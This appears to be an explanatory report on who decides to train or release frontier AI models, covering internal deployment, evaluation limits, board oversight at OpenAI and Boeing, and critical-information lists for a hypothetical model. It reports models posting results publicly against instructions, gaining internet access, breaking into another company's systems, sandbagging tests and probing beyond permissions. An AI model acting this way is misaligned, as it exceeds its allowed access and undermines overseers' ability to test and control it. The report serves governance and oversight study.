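# Who Decides to Train or Release a Frontier AI Model, and What They Must Be Told

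## The decisions a developer makes about a frontier model, and who takes part in them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. During training, a large cluster of computers adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, for weeks or months until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, operate software and work through long tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

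Between planning a training run and making the model public, people at the company decide several times what the model may do and who may use it. Any choice that expands either one, from the start of training onward, is a release decision. The company makes most of these choices itself, so a lot depends on which of its people know what and which can refuse.

### Five decisions about one model

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron.

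Heron begins when the research lead asks to use the company's largest cluster for four months, a request somebody has to grant. The company already knows a lot at this point. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a developer could report before a run starts: its dates, the computing power and data it will use, how capable the model should become, whether that comes near any risk threshold, and who will test the model and for how many weeks. The capability forecast is the least certain of these, because training can produce surprises. If Heron turns out stronger than planned, the company can halt the run or delete the result, but it loses money and time. OpenAI made a choice of this kind in August 2026, when it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and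 reward) on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Stopping a training run reverses nearly all of its effects as long as nothing has left the cluster, but that isn't guaranteed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model still in training gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

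Next, Heron's developers want to use it themselves, to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems for real work, before or without public release. The company can cut off access quickly, but the work Heron has already done stays in the code, the training data and the research results. Some effects also reach outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was instructed to report its results only on an internal chat system but also posted them on a public site. The posting revealed an improved way to train a small model, which was harmless. Staff soon closed the posting, but by then other people had read it and built on the method, so OpenAI could not take it back. Later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it.

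The company then offers Heron to a few customers. It knows who they are, can monitor their use and can end any customer's access, but it can't take back what they have already learned or built. Such limited releases have become common for the strongest models. In June 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners, at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. In September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon a limited release instead of a public one, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

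The company can release Heron to everyone in two ways. It can serve the model, which means keeping the weights on its own computers and letting users send in requests. It can then log or block requests, ban users, repair the model or switch it off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, points out that nobody can contain the model after that, and that others can train it further to get around its safeguards. Serving a model can still lead to harm, since a user may carry out an attack in the first week, but the developer keeps the means to prevent the next one. Because a developer that publishes the weights gives up those means, it has to judge the risks correctly before release.

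The last decision is whether to restrict or withdraw Heron, which is a real option only if the company serves the model. A withdrawal can take only hours. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic chose to disable both models for all users, and by 9:59 that evening requests to them returned errors that pointed users to an older model, according to *Grounded*, in the newsletter aicentral. A withdrawal can also be reversed. Two weeks later, TechCentral reported, Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Restrictions can be partial, too. Before the order, Fable 5 passed requests about biology or cybersecurity to a weaker model. A sudden withdrawal mainly hurts customers whose own products depend on the model.

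### Why internal use needs its own decision

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to treat internal use of a model as a decision in its own right, rather than as a part of development that precedes the real decision at launch. A model inside the company often has access that customers don't have, including to training systems, security controls and the model's weights. Few outsiders examine it. It also tends to be more capable than anything on the market, because companies use their best models internally first. OpenAI staff used GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Researchers also work with variants that lack the usual safeguards, to measure the worst a model can do.

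An employee with access may then misuse or steal the model, or the model may take harmful actions on its own. Either could lead to stolen weights, a large cyberattack or sabotaged research. Sabotage is the least visible of these and may be the hardest to reverse, because internal models increasingly write the code and produce the data used to build their successors. A fault in Heron could pass into the next model before any customer has used either one.

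Ordinary products rarely hurt strangers while still in testing, but in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were never aboard.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) instead includes any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use it too. The task-based definition seems more useful for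 decisions. Once Heron is on sale, the company may still expand its internal role from suggesting code to changing the training system unsupervised, and a rule that covers only unreleased models would not apply to that change.

Developers also find faults through internal use, so none of this is a case against it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behaviour of the model that posted its results. Because OpenAI had kept the use limited and monitored, it could pause access, write new tests from the failures, add safeguards and then restore access. The argument supports a deliberate decision about internal use that sets out which staff may use the model, with which tools and what monitoring, and who may end the use. Until recently, almost nothing was visible about how companies make that decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*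 that far less is known about it than about public releases. OpenAI set out a formal step of this kind in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from there to outside users.

### Why the evidence is uncertain

Each of these decisions depends largely on evaluations, which are tests that score a model on a fixed set of tasks, but a good score for Heron is weaker evidence than it seems.

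Nobody can test a model in every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this and describes all its measurements as proxies. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions may never appear in a test, but it will occur regularly in a popular product.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. Testers who have little time or leave out tools that customers will have may record that Heron cannot do something that a determined user later gets it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes experiments in which models themselves performed below their ability during evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.

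Companies also often test a bare model with single questions, while customers use it inside software that lets it search, run programs and take many steps in a row. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared such conditions and found that measured safety changed between them, by amounts that differed as much as tenfold between models. Results can also depend on how a prompt is worded. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, measured how readily a model flatters its user, the result moved by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt took the form of a question. The paper is mainly about the possibility that a model detects it is in a test and acts differently. It uses the term "evaluation differential" for the difference in behaviour between a recognisable test and ordinary use on the same task. Until someone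 has measured that difference for Heron, the finding that it refuses dangerous requests shows only that it refuses them in tests.

In one case, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect models to behave better when they detect a test. Models with better scores still tended to do better in practice, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking them. This helps a company that wants to know whether Heron is better behaved than its predecessor. It helps much less in estimating how often Heron will misbehave among millions of users, which is closer to what the company needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

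*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a partial remedy for tests that a model can recognize. Developers take the opening parts of past conversations, remove identities, have the new model write the next reply and check the result. Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test, and testers don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong. The method works less well when a model uses tools, because testers must rebuild the files and systems that the original session relied on, and flaws in the imitation can reveal the test. The recent serious failures have also occurred during tool use, so for now simulation can support a small, monitored release but can't replace one.

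### Five roles, and two ways to separate knowledge from power

A decision right is recognised authority to recommend, approve, veto or stop an action. In Heron's company, each decision involves five roles. Testers supply evidence, a safety committee weighs it and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive approves. A committee of the board can veto a release, and the engineer on duty ought to be able to stop a running system. Others, such as the security team that must prepare for launch day, have no vote and need only be told in time to do their work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates some of these roles similarly, with an advisory group that recommends, company leadership that approves or rejects, and a board committee that oversees.

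Vetoing and stopping share a role here, but they work at different speeds. A veto blocks a step the company has not yet taken, and a board can exercise one at a scheduled meeting. Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a deployment or a running system without first persuading anyone else. It may have to be used at any hour, and it needs a mechanism to carry out the halt. OpenAI built a central control that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of a halt order, IT之家 reported. Vetoes tend to be less visible. The chair of OpenAI's board safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the nonprofit's oversight of the company.

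The decision to release Heron can go wrong even if every one of these posts is filled. Suppose the chief executive approves the public release after reading a one-page summary, which states that Heron crossed no threshold for cyberattack skills. The summary omits that the testers had ten days instead of the planned four weeks and ran Heron without the tools that customers will have, which they disclosed on page 40 of their report. Nobody lied to her and her approval is valid, but she made the decision without knowing how limited the tests were.

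Two months earlier, during Heron's internal use, an engineer on the night shift saw in the logs that Heron kept trying to reach a system outside its permissions. Only the research lead could pause it. Woken by a phone call, the research lead wanted to see more evidence before giving up a day of experiments, so the engineer began assembling a case while Heron continued to run. The engineer knew about the problem but had no authority to pause Heron, so a better report to the chief executive would not have helped him. Giving him that authority would not have helped the chief executive with her own decision.

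### Terms for joining the two

Developers, and the people who study them, use several devices to bring facts and authority together.

- A critical-information list is a short list, agreed in advance, of facts that must reach a decision-maker because they could change a decision. If Heron's list had included "testing was shorter than planned", page 40 would have been on page one.
- A decision trigger is a finding or event, fixed in advance, that requires a decision or a set response. For example, any repeated attempt by Heron to exceed its permissions could suspend internal use automatically, which would have spared the engineer his argument.
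- A review gate is a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body has reviewed set evidence. Heron's company might allow no customer access until the safety committee has read the full test report, perhaps along with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
- A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's rules call for stronger safeguards or a new decision. One of OpenAI's lies at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
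- Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. If Heron's filters catch most requests for help with cyberattacks, the residual risk comes from the requests that get through (marginal risk is something else, the risk a developer adds to what would exist anyway).
- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one.

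Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers withhold release or end development when a model crosses a threshold, while others require specific safeguards at each successive threshold. OpenAI took the second approach with a model called Astra. In September 2026 it judged the model capable enough to need extra layers of protection during both development and release, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

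A threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to check it. If Heron scores just under a threshold after ten days of testing without tools, it may well exceed that threshold when customers use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore asks developers to leave a safety margin for abilities that testers failed to draw out and for safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave no such margin.

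## Boards that learned too late: OpenAI in 2022–2023 and Boeing's 737 MAX

Heron's chief executive approved a release based on a one-page summary, and the directors above her would probably have seen less. A board meets a few times a year. Most of its members work elsewhere, and they learn about the company's products mainly from the executives they supervise. Yet the board holds the strongest decision right in the company because it can dismiss the chief executive.

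OpenAI's board used that right against Sam Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", Fortune (2024) reported. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and shareholders then persuaded a Delaware court that Boeing's directors might be liable for having no way to learn about safety problems. That ruling sets out what directors must do to stay informed, and OpenAI's board is a good case for testing how widely the standard applies.

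### What reached OpenAI's directors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2022 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that built and sold its models. The founders gave the board a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Toner similarly said, in an interview in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that the public mission had to come before profits and investors. A board with that duty needs to hear about a risky launch early.

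OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner says that nobody told the board beforehand and that its members found out on Twitter. She first said this on a podcast in May 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She repeated it under oath two years later, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was testifying in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who accuses the company and Altman of betraying its nonprofit mission.

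OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about Toner's claims. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' account. They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Their argument has some merit, since few people at the company expected ChatGPT to be a hit. But it supports the claim that the board had little to learn, and doesn't show that anyone told the board about the release. Giving a much larger public access to an existing model is also a release decision, even if the weights don't change.

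In late 2022, Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had to review new models before users got them. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the incident at the trial, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company should get used to following its safety process while the stakes were still low.

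Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the tests in India had used GPT-4. It then corrected itself, confirming that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests in advance. The public knows how the directors learned of the skipped review only from journalists. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a board meeting that had lasted hours and in which Altman had not brought it up.

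If the reporting is right, Altman also misinformed the directors about what the safety board had approved. In late 2022 he told them that it had cleared several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that it had not approved the most controversial ones, according to Ronan Farrow, one of The New Yorker's two reporters, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Hagey reports that Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements when it had approved one. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's lawyers had told him that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review.

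None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned. Musk founded a competitor, xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wants tens of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal. OpenAI calls the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor. Its lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety is better than xAI's. Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

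The written evidence also has limits. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct and sent it only to the independent directors. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever also conceded that he had taken much of the material from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, without checking it himself. Murati has since testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

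According to Lopatto's (2026) courtroom report for The Verge, Altman's testimony dealt with how he was dismissed. He said that it had come as a complete shock and that he had warned the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. According to Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, he also gave The New Yorker several on-the-record interviews but often could not remember the events its reporters asked about. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety.

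Even if Altman honestly forgot about India and confused one approved feature with three, the directors still discovered the first mistake through a chance conversation and the second because Toner asked for paperwork. None of these accounts describes a rule requiring anyone to tell the directors that a model had skipped its safety review. In December 2023 OpenAI published rules that allowed the board to reverse management's release decisions, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI enables board to ‘override’ the CEO’s model release decisions* (2023). That power was useful, but it would not have helped directors who did not know a decision had been made.

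### Delaware's duty of oversight

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Delaware's courts therefore decide what their directors owe them.

Directors' duty to oversee a company is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care business that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over unlawful payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for informing them about its compliance with the law. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court said directors could breach this duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, including the warnings ("red flags") it brings them.

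Either breach requires bad faith. Goodwin (2019) explains that a plaintiff has to show that directors knew they weren't doing their job or that they ignored red flags. Showing that a reporting system failed or worked badly is not enough. The requirement matters because Delaware lets companies waive their directors' personal liability for carelessness, as most do, but not for bad faith.

A shareholder normally brings the claim as a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

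For two decades plaintiffs rarely got past the first hearing. The Delaware Supreme Court made it easier in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a large American ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had made, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, it then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted the existing shareholders. One of them sued. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, he alleged that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that the minutes of the board's meetings never mentioned them.

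Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food-safety rules and that managers briefed them on operations. The court rejected both arguments. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that following regulations does not imply that the board monitors safety. The briefings were not enough either, because managers decided whether to mention food safety in them. If a board could satisfy Caremark with reports that left out whatever managers wished, the duty would be what the court called "a chimera" (quoted in JD Supra). Directors must make their own effort to be informed about a risk that is "essential and mission critical".

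This matches Toner's complaint closely. OpenAI's directors, like Blue Bell's, attended briefings whose contents the chief executive chose.

### Boeing, its regulator and its board

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply upward. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

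The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane. The agency must approve every American airliner design, but Congress allows it to delegate parts of the work to manufacturers. Boeing selected and paid some of its own employees to check designs against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf, and by the end of the MAX programme they were handling most of the plane's certification plans. The FAA delegates this work because a manufacturer's engineers know the plane best and the agency could not hire enough people to repeat what they do.

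It also leaves the regulator dependent on the company for its facts, even on matters it keeps for itself. The FAA's own staff decided how much training MAX pilots needed. Boeing originally told them that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and then extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training group about this change. The group left MCAS out of its report, and American airlines' manuals left it out as well. (Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.)

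OpenAI had no close counterpart to this kind of delegation in 2022. Such delegation requires a public authority that has written a standard and can take the work back, and no government office had to approve GPT-4. The Deployment Safety Board did include a second company, Microsoft, but Microsoft wanted the model for its own search engine and went ahead in India without the review. A checker with a commercial interest in the launch is a poor substitute for a regulator like the FAA, even one that delegates most of its work.

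Boeing's directors could not point to the FAA's approval in place of their own oversight any more than Blue Bell's could point to food inspectors. When pension funds sued them, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused in September 2021 to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so these are allegations that survived a first test. They drew on a large set of internal documents, however, and Zurn was specific about what the board had lacked:

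- No committee of the board had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly with financial risk.
- The board did not discuss safety regularly or receive regular reports on it. Managers reported when they chose to, and what they reported was favourable or concerned business strategy.
- No rule required managers to pass safety warnings to the board. Employees could take concerns to internal review bodies, but those bodies had no link to the directors.

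Zurn also allowed the claim that the board had ignored a red flag. After the Lion Air crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. They treated the crash largely as a publicity problem and left the plane's safety to management. Zurn inferred bad faith partly from press interviews in which the lead director described safety oversight that the board's records did not support.

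Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of cases in which Delaware judges have found that directors may be personally liable after product-safety disasters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their safety oversight in a form they can give to shareholders who demand company records. The advice is sound because judges in these cases treat a subject's absence from the minutes as evidence that nobody discussed it. But the advice also gives boards a reason to produce minutes regardless of the quality of the discussion.

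### The legal test applied to OpenAI

A hypothetical Caremark claim against OpenAI's directors, brought by someone with the right to sue, would cover the year between ChatGPT's launch and Altman's dismissal.

The plaintiff would begin by arguing that model safety was mission critical. That is easy to argue in the ordinary sense of the words, because OpenAI existed to make powerful AI safe and beneficial, but harder to argue in law. Caremark grew out of violations of law, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. They dismissed most of a 2009 suit against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses for this reason. Blue Bell and Boeing sold heavily regulated products, but in 2022 no American statute required a safety review before the release of a language model, so the rule that Microsoft didn't follow in India was a private one.

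If the court accepted the point anyway, it would then ask whether the directors had tried to set up a reporting system. OpenAI's board does poorly when judged by the gaps found at Boeing. It had no safety committee until May 2024. It received briefings, some of them long, but management could leave out an event like the one in India. Nothing in the public accounts suggests a rule for passing warnings up to the board. The directors' best answer would be that OpenAI, unlike Blue Bell, had a body dedicated to safety reviews, and that Toner obtained its documents when she asked. A judge might accept that, since the law requires only a good-faith effort. But Boeing had internal review bodies too, and they did not count as oversight by the board.

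A claim that the directors ignored red flags looks weaker. They learned of the Indian test and of the missing approvals, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists India among the reasons they eventually dismissed Altman. They were slow to act. Bloomberg Government reported Sutskever's testimony that he had thought about his concerns for around a year before the vote, and Toner says Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each problem. But directors who ask for documents, stop believing the explanations they hear and remove the chief executive have not consciously disregarded a warning.

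The case against the directors would probably fail because the plaintiff couldn't prove bad faith. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so if Altman did mislead the board, the directors would have a defence. This is slightly perverse, since a more skilful deception would protect the directors better. A plaintiff might do better suing Altman himself. In a case about McDonald's in January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags to those above them. That duty fits the Indian episode better than anything in Marchand, but the plaintiff would again have to prove bad faith.

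A derivative suit would also require a loss, because it recovers what the company lost. ChatGPT made OpenAI far more valuable, and no one has identified any loss to the company from the Indian test. When a skipped safety review happens to end well, a court has almost nothing to act on.

### Where this standard falls short for AI

Requiring bad faith makes sense, because few competent people would join a board if every mistake put their savings at risk, and judges are bad at second-guessing business decisions. But it means the law deals only with directors who didn't try, and a board can try hard and still fail to understand a frontier model. In testimony reported by Lopatto, Toner said that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and that the safety board's methods became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Directors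 who conscientiously read the safety board's reports would have satisfied Delaware law and might still have known little about the model.

The same problem limits what a reporting system can do. Judges ask whether one exists, whether it covers the critical risk and whether the board uses it, but not whether the reports are accurate or complete enough to support a decision. Heron's board could have a safety committee that met every month, received a written report and kept excellent minutes. If those reports left out the same facts as the chief executive's one-page summary, the committee would pass the legal test and still approve the release without knowing them. At Boeing, a better question might have produced a clear answer, such as that MCAS relied on a single sensor. But if a director asks how often an AI model will misbehave among millions of users, there may be nobody at the company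 who knows.

Caremark is also poorly suited to protecting the public, because the directors' liability, as Weinstein and colleagues describe it, runs to the stockholders. Boeing's directors settled the case for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The families of the dead passengers had to bring their own claims against the company. In aviation, the interests of stockholders and the public overlap a good deal, because a crash is highly visible and badly hurts the manufacturer. They overlap less in AI. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, investigators may never trace the harm to the model, and the developer's share price may not move. A catastrophe could also cost outsiders far more than the company is worth, and no suit on the company's behalf could make the directors take the excess into account.

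Court rulings also come late; Zurn's came almost three years after the Lion Air crash. The prospect of liability may make other boards more careful, and Boeing's board did create a permanent safety committee in 2019, but a lawsuit brought after the harm can't stop a model from being released.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. It argues that people control an AI developer's decisions only if they have the information, authority, independence and time to intervene while they can still change the outcome. OpenAI's directors had formal authority, and several were independent of management, but they learned about ChatGPT and Bing's test in India too late to intervene. The paper also calls for companies to record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and whether the challenge changed anything.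 Such a record would have shown in advance that the Indian test had no approval. It would help less with a misleading evaluation, because people can accurately record a decision based on poor evidence.

They also argue that a stop authority is unproven until someone has used or tested it. OpenAI's board used its greatest power when it removed Altman, but the attempt failed. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. If the directors had been able to delay one feature or order a review of the Indian test, they might not have needed to remove him.

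### Nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

One of these objections did not apply to OpenAI, because it had a nonprofit board. The directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its charitable purpose, so OpenAI's board could treat the safety of strangers as its main job without justifying it as good for shareholders. McCauley's testimony indicates that the structure still depended on Altman's candor. She was concerned that he was not forthcoming enough with the board for its unusual arrangement to work. Directors with a wider duty need to know more, and nonprofit status does not give them that information.

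Nonprofit status also makes the duty harder to enforce, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, who have many charities to supervise and would usually learn about a skipped safety review from the press, if at all.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the nonprofit still controls. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This protects directors legally if they delay a profitable model because it might hurt outsiders, but it rarely compels them to do so. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of any interest those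 people have in the public benefit. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake, generally 2 percent of the shares, can sue over how the board balances these interests, so a victim of a cyberattack could not.

A company can add its own protections. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a separate trust that elects some of its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment from OpenAI that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This commitment goes further than the statute, and the attorneys general can enforce it, but only for decisions that come before the board. In 2022, neither the ChatGPT launch nor the Indian test went to the board.

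## The military commander's list of critical information, applied to a model release

OpenAI's directors found out about a skipped safety review because an employee happened to mention it in a hallway. A military commander can also miss a fact that should change a decision, even though headquarters receives more reports than anyone can read. The US armed forces handle this with commander's critical information requirements, a short list of questions whose answers a commander needs to make a decision. Joint doctrine, the rules the services share, defines them as "elements of information the commander identifies as being critical to timely decision making" (quoted in Bolton and Prescott, 2024, *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements*).

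An AI company could write such a list for a model like Heron with little effort. The Army has about a century of experience with what goes wrong with these lists, and the company could learn from it.

### From a decision to a question

Joint doctrine divides the commander's questions into two classes. Priority intelligence requirements are about the adversary and the environment. Friendly force information requirements are about the commander's own side, such as whether units, supplies and support are ready. Most decisions need both. For example, a general deciding whether to send the reserve to block a river crossing needs to know whether the enemy has brought up bridging equipment and whether the reserve has fuel.

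Bolton and Prescott advise staff officers to work out first which decisions the commander will probably face, and then what the commander would need to know for each. The staff can write each decision in a fixed form, such as "*if* the enemy moves its bridges to the northern crossing, *and* the reserve has fuel and an open road, *then* the commander decides whether to send the reserve." This helps the staff predict when the decision will come up, but the commander still makes it. If the decision exceeds the commander's authority, the staff alert the next higher headquarters when the same conditions occur.

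The Army has stricter rules for questions about the enemy. According to *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Spinuzzi, 2007), each question should cover only one thing, support a decision, identify a specific fact or event that somebody can observe, and give the latest time at which the answer is still useful. That time depends on how long the response takes. If the reserve needs six hours to reach the river, even an accurate report comes too late if it arrives three hours before the crossing.

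Intelligence officers usually propose the questions about the enemy, and planners propose the ones about the commander's own forces. Only the commander can approve them, according to Marine Corps University's *2-31 CCIRs*. A headquarters also has to decide how the answers will reach the commander. *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a best-practice guide from the Joint Staff's training directorate (J7), recommends specifying what counts as notification (a phone call or an email), who must receive it and how soon. Otherwise, an officer may email an aide and wrongly assume that the commander has been told.

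The guide keeps "wake-up criteria" separate from the list of critical information. These are events a commander wants to hear about at once but may not have to make a decision about, such as an aircraft crash or a command post being out of contact for more than two hours. At Heron's company, a long outage might justify waking the chief executive, but it has little to do with whether Heron is safe to release.

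### Why the lists go wrong

Officers have complained for decades that these lists are too long or go unused. In a 1948 book that Spinuzzi quotes, a corps intelligence officer thought his colleagues considered the list essential for writing an order and then ignored it. He said no unit in combat had ever sent him specific answers to his specific questions. In 1955 Colonel Elias Townsend, an Army instructor, complained that officers were calling every type of information essential, which made it hard to find the few facts a commander needed.

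Lists also become disconnected from the decisions they are meant to inform. Bolton and Prescott report that staffs in recent exercises misunderstood what the list was for and often treated any event serious enough to report as critical information. They suggest printing beside each question the decision it informs and when the commander expects to make that decision.

Some questions seem important even though nobody can name the decision they would inform. An Army manual from 1994 gives the example of whether the enemy will use chemical weapons. It tells the staff to find the decisions behind the question by working out how their own side would respond, such as by moving its supply routes or sending out decontamination units. The question "Is Heron deceptive?" has the same problem until the company has settled what it would do if the answer were yes.

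A list can also go out of date. *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* (Salerno, 2025) describes an exercise in which the US 1st Armored Division planned to win by moving fast. A difficult river crossing slowed it and gave the enemy time to set up air defences, so the division switched to a slower plan of destroying those defences first. Its staff had kept updating their questions about the enemy, but they did not revise the questions about their own forces until after a review halfway through the exercise. Salerno thinks regular revision would have shown them that the new plan depended on how long their helicopters could stay in the air, and therefore on forward refuelling points.

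Military writers disagree about how closely the list should follow decisions. Bolton and Prescott want every question tied to a decision. Joint Staff J7 considers a list confined to predictable decisions too narrow for senior commanders, who also need broad assessments of whether a campaign is working. Spinuzzi objects to using a short list to limit what the commander sees, because a commander who gets only selected items can't notice patterns in the rest. A developer can meet Spinuzzi's objection fairly easily by treating the list as a minimum. Heron's chief executive should get answers to the questions on the list and still be able to read the whole test report.

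### A list for Heron

The list below is an illustration. Its percentages and time limits are guesses, and it does not describe any company's practice. Heron and its users take the place of the adversary and the environment:

| Decision | Question | Indicator | Trigger | Recipient | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
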